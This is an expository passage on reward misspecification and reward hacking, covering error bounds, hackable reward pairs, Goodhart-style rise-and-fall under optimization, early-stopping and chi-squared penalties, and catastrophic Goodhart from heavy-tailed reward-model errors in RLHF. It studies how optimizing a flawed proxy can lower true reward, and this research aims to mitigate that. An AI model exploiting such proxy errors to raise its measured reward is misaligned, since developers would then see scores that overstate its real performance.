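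### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose the proxy reward r̃ is within ε of the true reward r for every state and action. If F is a policy's occupancy measure (its discounted visit counts), the policy's value is

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Value is therefore linear in the reward. Doubling the reward doubles every policy's value, and adding two rewards adds their values. The visits total 1/(1−γ), so an error of at most ε per visit changes any policy's value by at most ε/(1−γ).

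Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̃ the best policy for the proxy. Then

$$J_r(\pi^*) \;\le\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi^*) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; J_{\tilde r}(\tilde\pi) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; J_r(\tilde\pi) + \tfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first and last steps switch between the two rewards, and the middle step holds because π̃ is the best policy for the proxy. An agent that optimises the proxy perfectly therefore loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) of true value. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2, compared with a maximum possible value of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

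The loss can reach this bound. If two actions have true rewards of 0.52 and 0.50 and the proxy gives both 0.51, an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 0.02 at every step, which adds up to 2. The loss is often smaller, though. Typing 0.6 instead of 0.8 for the machine makes ε = 0.2, so the bound is 4, but the agent loses only 1.1. Gentle running has a return 1.1 higher than full speed, so an error below 0.055 in each reward cannot change which one the agent prefers.

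A small error everywhere is enough for safety, but it isn't necessary. For example, adding 1,000 to every reward makes ε very large but doesn't change the ranking of policies. This matters for reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers from a language model people will prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the overall level of the model's scores is arbitrary.

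### Errors that are small on average

Developers can rarely check a reward at every state-action pair. They usually fit a reward model to a dataset and measure its average error there, which can be tiny even if the model is badly wrong about pairs that seldom appear in the data.

In a problem with one state and two actions, suppose action A has a reward of 0.5 under both the true reward and the proxy, while action B has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. If B makes up one in 10,000 training examples, the proxy's average error is 0.0001. If the error were that small for every state-action pair, optimizing the proxy would lose at most 0.02 of true value when γ = 0.99. But all of the error is on B, so the best policy for the proxy always takes B and has a true value of 0, while always taking A would give 50.

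The average fails because it weights each pair by its frequency in the data, while the trained policy visits pairs at quite different rates. If a policy visits every pair at most C times as often as it occurs in the data, the policy's own average error is at most C times the measured one. For the policy that always takes B, C is 10,000, so the bound allows an error of 1 at every step and guarantees nothing. The agent chooses B because the proxy overrates it, so more data of the same kind would change this only if it altered the proxy's score for B.

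*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies the same problem for language models. It measures a reward model's error as the average squared error on the original model's answers, and proves lower bounds that show why coverage is also necessary. Coverage means that the original model produces good answers often enough for the average to reflect how accurately the reward model scores them.

### Policies that switch abruptly

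*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) notes the standard result that the best achievable values change by at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest change in any reward. However, a small change in reward can still switch the best policy abruptly. For the machine, gentle running and full speed tie when the reward for gentle running is about 0.6897. Lowering that reward from 0.690 to 0.689 switches the best policy from always running gently to always running at full speed.

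Xu proves that such a cliff exists wherever two actions tie for best. The proof works backwards from the table of action values. It raises the entry for one of the tied actions by a tiny amount x, then solves the Bellman equation for the reward that would produce the new table:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_b Q(s',b).$$

This reward differs from the old one by at most (1+γ)x, but it makes the action with the raised entry the only best one. Even if the policy chooses uniformly at random among m tied actions, the probability of that action jumps from 1/m to 1. The policy is stable only if the best action in each state is unique and stays unique for all nearby rewards.

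This is consistent with the bound of 2ε/(1−γ), because switching policies at a tie loses almost no return under the reward that produced the tie. If the true reward for gentle running were 0.690, switching to full speed would lose about 0.003. The switch loses 1.1 because the true reward is 0.8, well away from the cliff. Cliffs are therefore a problem mainly when the tied policies differ in some way that the proxy leaves out.

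Xu argues that this is common in language models. If a model earns reward only for a correct final answer, short and long answers tie, and so do sound reasoning and a justification made up afterwards. A slight change to the reward can break these ties. Developers can do this deliberately, for example by adding a small length penalty so that the shortest correct answers score highest. The theorem concerns exactly optimal policies, though, and trained models are not exactly optimal. It shows how a small change to the reward could cause a sudden change in behaviour, but a particular change in a real model may have another cause.

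Entropy regularisation turns the cliff into a slope. At each step it adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. The best policy then gives each action the probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}},$$

where Q includes the entropy bonuses for later steps. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than Δ, the total probability that moves between actions in any state is at most Δ/(2α(1−γ)). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, changing the reward by 0.001 moves at most 5 percentage points.

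The smoothing that provides this stability also makes the agent take worse actions more often. With two actions and α = 0.1, if one action's value is 0.1 below the other's, the agent still takes it 27% of the time. The smoothing also does not correct the proxy. If the proxy puts the wrong action ahead by 1, the agent takes that action more than 99.99% of the time at the same α.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

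The bounds so far concern the best policy for the proxy. Real training passes through many policies and may stop well short of the best one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore ask whether *any* improvement under the proxy could be a change for the worse. They call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

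$$J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\tilde r}(\pi) < J_{\tilde r}(\pi').$$

The proxy and true rewards are unhackable if no policy has a higher proxy value but a lower true value than another policy. Two policies may still have equal value under one reward and different values under the other.

The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a reward, and a policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies.

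| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

In the second row, the proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward gives 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two together. In the last row, the proxy prefers cleaning two rooms to cleaning one, but the true reward is 3 for the kitchen alone and only 2.5 for the other two rooms together. A proxy can safely leave out one of three equal rooms, but not two. It can safely treat unequal rooms as equal only if their true values don't differ too much. A designer who looked only at the proxy could not tell which cases were safe.

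The safe cases also depend on the robot cleaning each room either always or never. If it can clean a room with some probability, the pair of rewards in the first row becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every time, earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, while the true reward ranks the kitchen policy higher.

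### Why randomised policies make almost every proxy hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that a wrong reward can rank policies wrongly in every finite MDP. Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that for at least one policy in it, the set also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. A reward is trivial on such a set if it gives all the policies the same value. If two non-trivial rewards rank the policies differently, they are hackable, meaning that switching from some policy in the set to another raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other.

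A bandit with three options shows the idea behind the proof. Let the true rewards of options A, B and C be 1, 0.5 and 0, and let the proxy rewards be 1, 0.6 and 0. The proxy ranks the three options correctly. But a policy that chooses A with probability 0.55 and C otherwise is worth 0.55 under both rewards, which is more than B's true value of 0.5 and less than B's proxy value of 0.6. The two rewards therefore rank this policy and B in opposite orders.

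The same argument works for longer tasks if the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of two policies for the whole run. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both, namely the one with the highest value under the second reward among those that are best under the first. Any policy that did better under the second reward would have to do worse under the first, which would be a reversal. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both. Under each reward, every other policy has the same value as some weighted coin toss between the best and the worst. If the weight for a policy is 50% under one reward and 60% under the other, as for option B, that policy and a toss with a weight of 55% form a reversed pair. So the weights must agree for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

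Ordinary policies choose each action from the current state alone, so they cannot remember a coin toss. In a corridor, an agent that tosses a coin once to choose between "always left" and "always right" moves steadily in one direction, while an agent that tosses at every step wanders. For ordinary policies, Skalse and colleagues instead use the occupancy measure, which represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Value is linear in those counts, so a reward defines a plane over the points, with value as the height. If two planes tilt in different directions, some direction leads up one and down the other. An open set of policies contains small steps in every direction that the environment allows, so it contains a step in such a direction, and the policies at its two ends form a reversed pair. No reversed pair exists only if one plane is flat or both tilt in the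 same direction.

Few proxies pass this test. Two rewards rank all ordinary policies the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a potential-based bonus (which covers adding a constant). Ignoring bad policies doesn't relax this condition, because the set of policies within some margin of the best contains an open set, however small the margin. So does the set of policies that are almost deterministic but explore a little.

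*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a second proof, which compares how the two values change as the action probabilities change. This proof does not require value to be linear, so it also applies to an agent that has the right reward but plans with the wrong transition probabilities.

### Finite sets of policies

The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as the cleaning robot's eight. Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward then has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. One way to find such a proxy is to gradually change the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict preference. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so stopping at the first new tie gives a proxy that changes the ranking without reversing any pair.

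The original theorem required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this is not enough and adds the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, all the ties occur at the same moment, and the proxy at that moment is trivial. The simplest example is a set of two policies, because a reward can only prefer the first, prefer the second or tie them.

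The factory machine is another such case. If we count all visits to the broken state together, the visit counts of every policy that chooses between the two settings at random each day lie on the straight line between the counts for gentle running and full speed. A reward of 0.7 for gentle running ranks all these policies correctly, a reward of 0.6 reverses every pair, and a reward of about 0.69 makes them all equal. No proxy for this machine can rank some pairs correctly and others wrongly. The 2026 paper describes the gap as minor, since most sets of policies meet the extra condition.

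The theorem does not provide a way to find a safe proxy without already knowing the true reward. Training also tends to produce policies outside the finite set, because most algorithms adjust probabilities gradually. Safe proxies may not be much simpler than the true reward either. Skalse and colleagues worked through an environment with two states and two actions, and therefore four deterministic policies. A simplified reward could give two of the policies equal value, but any reward that gave three of them equal value gave the fourth the same value too.

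### Remote and tiny reversals

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts a reversal even if training would never encounter it. A behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is enough to make a pair hackable. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. It is not a concern if the proxy undervalues this behaviour. It is more worrying if the proxy undervalues simple behaviours, because an agent may learn them early and then lose them as training continues to raise the proxy reward.

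The definition also ignores how much the two rewards disagree. In the three-option bandit, the mixture scores only 0.05 higher than B under the true reward, and B scores 0.05 higher than the mixture under the proxy. The pair is therefore hackable, but always choosing A is the best policy under both rewards, so an agent that fully optimises the proxy loses no true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies wrong transition probabilities and counts a reversal only if the true and wrong models rank two policies in opposite orders, each by more than a set margin. The argument is simpler for wrong rewards. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward everywhere, a policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most ε/(1−γ). The theorem on open sets shows that reversals exist, but none can exceed this margin under both rewards. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and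 1, the margin is 1 and the largest possible value is 100.

Errors in transitions are more dangerous by this measure than errors in rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in every reward can cause a reversal of at most 0.1. Sending 0.001 of the probability to the wrong next states can cause a reversal of about 9, because one wrong transition can affect all the rewards that follow.

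*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the best one for the current proxy and a trusted reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, in which hacking means getting less true reward than a reference policy.

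Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. The first claim follows from their theorem, since a learned reward will hardly ever match the true ranking exactly. The second is too strong, because a hackable proxy can still have a harmless optimum, as the bandit shows. They themselves write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does imply that showing a proxy ranks the obvious options correctly is not enough to prove it safe.

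### Tasks that no reward can express

All these results assume that a true reward exists and that the designer has failed to write it down, but for some tasks no such reward exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider a designer who knows which policies are acceptable and looks for a Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state, action and next state) that makes exactly those policies best.

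Suppose a factory alternates between a day shift and a night shift and can use steel or aluminium on each. The designer wants the two shifts to use different metals but doesn't mind which shift uses which. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then either metal is optimal on each shift. Using steel on both shifts is therefore optimal too, which the designer wanted to rule out.

Allowing the acceptable policies to differ in value does not solve the problem. The shifts come at the same times whatever the factory uses, so each policy's value is the sum of a day part and a night part. The values of the two acceptable policies therefore have the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the task is to always move in the same direction,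 whichever it is. They also describe a less troubling case, in which the designer distinguishes between policies that differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches.

An algorithm can test whether a task has a suitable reward. It computes the visit counts of the acceptable policies and of every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, the requirement that the acceptable policies be equally good and better than the rest becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities in the rewards. Linear programming then finds a solution or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Abel and colleagues ran this test on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks that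 had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The test requires the designer to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that is correct in a simulator may therefore be wrong in the factory, even though the task is the same.

### The axioms behind a reward

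Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* states exactly when this is true of a goal. It treats a goal as preferences between lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Some Markov reward represents these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The theorem also has a formal version in Lean.

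| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent | Serving both justice and mercy, if the two are not comparable |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change their order | Earning as much as possible with an average safety score of at least 0 |
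| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one | The same safety constraint |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Using different metals on the two shifts |

The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility for each history. They already give a reward of a sort, since each step can earn the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. If u is the utility, t is a first step and h is what follows, the axiom gives

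$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is the familiar discounted sum, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

Safety constraints conflict with independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. A careful plan earns 5 with a score of 0, and a reckless plan earns 10 with a score of −1, so the company prefers the careful plan. Now suppose it mixes each plan half and half with a very safe one that earns 0 and scores 1. The reckless mixture earns 5 with a score of 0, and the careful mixture earns 2.5 with a score of 0.5, so the company prefers the reckless mixture. Adding information to the state would not help, because the constraint applies to an average over runs, not to events within a single run.

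The fifth axiom is the most open to dispute because ordinary goals easily break it. It allows a first step to weaken or erase a preference between two futures, but not to reverse it. The factory's goal breaks the axiom because using steel by day makes aluminium the better choice at night, and vice versa. Taking turns and avoiding repetition reverse preferences in the same way, and risk aversion can too. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it. If its designer dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the best choice is the number the agent did not receive, so that the total is always 1.

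A reward function can usually express goals of this kind if the state is enlarged. If the state includes the metal that the last shift used, a reward of 1 for switching metals is enough. But the designer has to know which part of the past is relevant.

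## What happens as a wrong reward is optimised harder

Almost every proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly. Whether training ever moves from the better policy of such a pair to the worse one depends on the path it takes and when the developer stops it. Often the true reward rises at first and later falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

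*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model answers a prompt with A 49% of the time, B 49% of the time and C 2% of the time. The true rewards for A, B and C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the proxy also responds to an irrelevant feature that is strongest in C. The proxy still looks good when answers are weighted by how often the model gives them, with a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward.

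Developers often train a model to maximise the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, which is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(proxy/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller β means optimising the proxy harder.

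| β | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The early gains come from replacing B with A, and the proxy ranks these two correctly. Once B has almost disappeared, the proxy reward can rise further only if C replaces A.

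The same thing happens without training if a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In this example, the expected true reward peaks at 0.844 with four samples, and with 19 or more it is lower than that of a single random answer. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) reports such a decline past a critical number of samples in real language models on mathematics and general-knowledge tests. Adding random noise to the scores before choosing an answer removed the decline. With a suitable noise distribution and very many samples, this has the same effect as a KL penalty.

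### Why the path turns

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. Like Skalse and colleagues, they treat each policy as a point given by its discounted visit counts. In a finite MDP, these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. Each reward corresponds to a direction in which value rises fastest. The angle between two such directions measures how much the rewards disagree, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. (The directions leave out any component along which no policy can move.)

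Suppose a robot decides whether to clean a floor and then whether to polish it. Cleaning earns 1 under both the true reward and the proxy. Polishing makes the floor slippery, so its true reward is −0.2, but its proxy reward is 0.2 because the floor shines. If x is the probability of cleaning and y the probability of polishing, the policies fill a square of points (x, y). The proxy increases fastest in the direction (1, 0.2) and the true reward in the direction (1, −0.2), about 23 degrees apart.

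The robot starts by tossing a coin for each decision, which gives a true reward of 0.4. Moving in the proxy's direction takes it to x = 1 and y = 0.6, where the true reward is 0.88. The probability of cleaning can't exceed 1, so the path turns and follows the edge of the square, where only y increases. When the robot always polishes, at y = 1, the proxy reward has risen from 1.12 to 1.2 and the true reward has fallen from 0.88 to 0.8.

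The same reasoning works in more dimensions. If the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, the true reward rises along the first part of the path. When the path reaches a face, it follows that face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. This explains why such decreases tend to come late in training. The argument assumes steepest ascent, which Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow only roughly.

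"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised harder. Its experiments used small grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states. Each environment had two randomly drawn reward functions. One was the true reward, and mixing the two in different proportions gave ten proxies. The experiments then computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation, for example by reducing the weight on an entropy bonus. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the other cases it was highest at full optimisation, though it could still be well below the best achievable value. The decreases were milder when agents discounted the future heavily.

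The pattern can occur without a neural network or a clever exploit, since all these policies came from value iteration on small, fully known problems. But 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because designers don't choose proxies by mixing random rewards.

### Stopping early

If training stopped at the peak, the later decrease would do no harm. The developer can't see the true reward, but may be able to put a limit θ on its angle from the proxy. A step along the path can lower some true reward within that limit only if the step makes an angle of more than 90° − θ with the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop before the first step for which

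$$\frac{J_{\tilde r}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\tilde r}(\pi_i)}{\|F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i}\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|\tilde r\|,$$

where F is the occupancy measure and ‖r̃‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. The left-hand side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance, which the developer can compute without knowing the true reward.

For the cleaning robot, θ is 22.6 degrees and the threshold, measured in the coordinates of the square, is 0.39. The proxy gains 1.02 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only 0.2 along the edge, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the true reward is highest.

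However, the rule has to protect against every true reward within the angle limit. If polishing were worth 0.1, the true reward would be within six degrees of the proxy, and stopping at the turn would give up 0.04 without preventing any loss. In the simulations, the rule prevented every decrease but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

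Overestimating θ makes training stop too soon. Underestimating it is worse, because the guarantee no longer holds and the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Visit counts are also hard to estimate in large problems. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where the true reward must not decrease.

A developer could also limit the agent's capabilities instead of its training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable agent does worse by maximising a proxy than by ignoring it, unless the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits to specify. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, maximising even a short proxy can be better than ignoring it. The theorem shows that a safe level of capability exists, but a developer would still have to find it.

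### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

An angle limit concerns all policies, while developers usually know only that a proxy works for behaviour they have seen. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that some base policy visits. The base policy might imitate human drivers or be a language model before reward training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

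This definition is narrower than hackability, which requires only one pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. The three-answer example meets the narrower definition because the correlation is 0.88, but the proxy's best policy has a true reward of 0.4, down from 0.743 before training.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how much true reward a policy can lose. If we scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1−ρ²) times an error, which also has variance 1. A new policy can change the average error by at most the square root of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

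$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{F^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{F^{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

where the visit counts F are scaled to add up to 1. Writing Δ for the change from the base policy and σ for a reward's standard deviation under it, we get

$$\frac{\Delta J_r}{\sigma_r} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\tilde r}}{\sigma_{\tilde r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

In the three-answer example, the policy that always gives A has a χ² divergence of 1.04. The bound guarantees it a gain of at least 0.086 in true reward, and the actual gain is 0.157. The policy that always gives C has a χ² divergence of 49, because C was rare. The bound allows it a loss of up to 0.37, and the actual loss is 0.343. The bound therefore separates the good change from the bad one, even though the proxy reward is higher for the bad one.

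The training objective follows from the bound. It is the proxy reward minus a penalty of

$$\sigma_{\tilde r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The base policy has no penalty, so if the estimate of ρ is right, a policy that maximises this objective does at least as well as the base policy. It may not do better, because the bound can be negative for every other policy.

### Why visits, and why χ²

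The usual KL penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of actions in each state. In longer tasks, a small change in those probabilities can greatly change where the agent ends up. Suppose a robot works at the top of a staircase and falls with probability 0.0001 at each step, after which it stays at the bottom. With γ = 0.99, about 1% of its discounted visits are to the bottom. If the probability of falling rises to 0.01, that share rises to about 50%, although the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities is only 0.036 nats per step at the top.

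A penalty on visits responds directly to this change. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can give a general lower bound on the change in true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because its answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

The χ² divergence also increases much more than the KL divergence when a rare outcome becomes much more likely. Raising the probability of an answer from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.08 and a χ² divergence of about 100. The penalty uses the square root of the χ² divergence, which is about 10 in this case.

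Nobody can list all the visit counts in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's visits from the base policy's, then estimate the divergence from that network's outputs. They tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, chatbot training and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with each penalty at its best strength.

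| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

In every task, training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy, while training with the χ² penalty produced a better one. For insulin, the penalty closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. For the pandemic it closed little of the gap, partly because penalising unfamiliar behaviour also discourages good policies that are unfamiliar. In the tomato task, training on the true reward did not find the best policy. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model stood in for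 the true reward, and χ² had only a small advantage over KL.

The comparison uses the true reward to select the best penalty strength, which a developer with only a proxy could not do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* criticises this and takes a more cautious approach. It considers every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If m is the policy's gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, the worst-case change in true reward is

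$$\rho\,m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

standard deviations. This bound is tighter than the earlier one. In the three-answer example it guarantees a gain of 0.109 from always giving A, up from 0.086. For always giving C it allows a loss of 0.343, which is exactly the actual loss.

In the traffic task, the new method's worst-case reward was −268, compared with about −19,600 for the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Its true reward was lower, at 12.7 standard deviations above the base policy instead of 16.9. It was also lower in chatbot training, but slightly higher in the insulin and pandemic tasks. The new method maximises worst-case reward, so its advantage there is expected, and the mixed results on true reward are more informative.

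The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward for states and actions that the base policy never visits, so under either method the worst case there has no lower limit. The 2026 paper leaves such visits out of its worst-case figures and reports them separately. In the traffic experiment, they made up about 0.04% of the older method's visits and none of the new method's. The new method also needs a value for ρ, and there is no principled way to choose one. Very low values made the policies too cautious, and high values made them rely too much on the proxy.

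### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The χ² bound assumes that the rewards have finite variance under the base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the standard KL penalty can fail completely if errors in the proxy have a heavy tail. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learned from human judgements scores a language model's answers, and it models the score as the answer's true reward plus an error.

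Suppose that the starting model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Their mean is 2. Now raise the probability of exceeding some large t from q = 1/t² to p = 10/t, leaving the relative probabilities of the answers on each side of t unchanged. The KL divergence is

$$p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For t = 10,000, the probability of a score above t rises from 0.00000001 to 0.001. The mean score increases by about 20, because 0.001 of the probability moves from ordinary scores to scores above 10,000, which average 20,000 with this tail. The KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. For t = 1,000,000, the probability rises to 0.00001, which gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Increasing t further makes the KL divergence as small as we like. Replacing the 10 in 10/t with a larger number makes the gain as large as we like, and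 the KL divergence still tends to zero as t grows.

This does not work if the tail is exponential. If scores exceed t with probability e^(−t), the same change requires about 10 nats whether t is 10,000 or 1,000,000. Even the most efficient way of raising the mean by 10 requires 7.6 nats. With 0.01 nats, the mean can rise by at most 0.15.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's proxy rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some policy can earn an enormous average proxy reward while its KL divergence from that model stays close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, a divergence this small leaves its average almost unchanged. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

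The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that when the KL penalty has a fixed weight, training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, which might still improve the true reward. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence near a fixed target, because the easiest way to raise the proxy reward is then to make rare errors more extreme.

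Robust estimators would not help here, because a reward model that overrates an answer gives it the same wrong score every time. A χ² penalty would weaken the incentive to seek extreme rewards. With the 1/t² tail, the χ² divergence is about 100 at both values of t, so increasing t does not reduce the penalty. With a heavier tail of 1/t^1.5, the divergence shrinks as 1/√t, and the incentive returns.

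### Light tails and independence

Kwa and colleagues also show that optimising a wrong reward harder can keep helping. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

It is a strong assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an error, and the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero when the true reward is outside the range −1 to 1, and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 2 when it is inside. Both the true reward and the error are light-tailed, and the average error is zero at every level of true reward. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an outstanding answer with no error. As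 we raise the minimum score for keeping an answer, nearly all the remaining answers have a true reward between −1 and 1, so the true reward stops improving.

Even with independent errors, selecting answers above a cutoff fails if the errors' tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward of the selected answers then returns to its original level as the cutoff rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes related results as a weak regime, where further optimisation becomes useless, and a strong regime, where the errors have even heavier tails compared with the true goal and further optimisation becomes harmful.

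To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined a small and a medium-sized reward model. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model looked approximately bell-shaped. So did the small model's scores for random sequences of tokens, but the medium-sized model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence.

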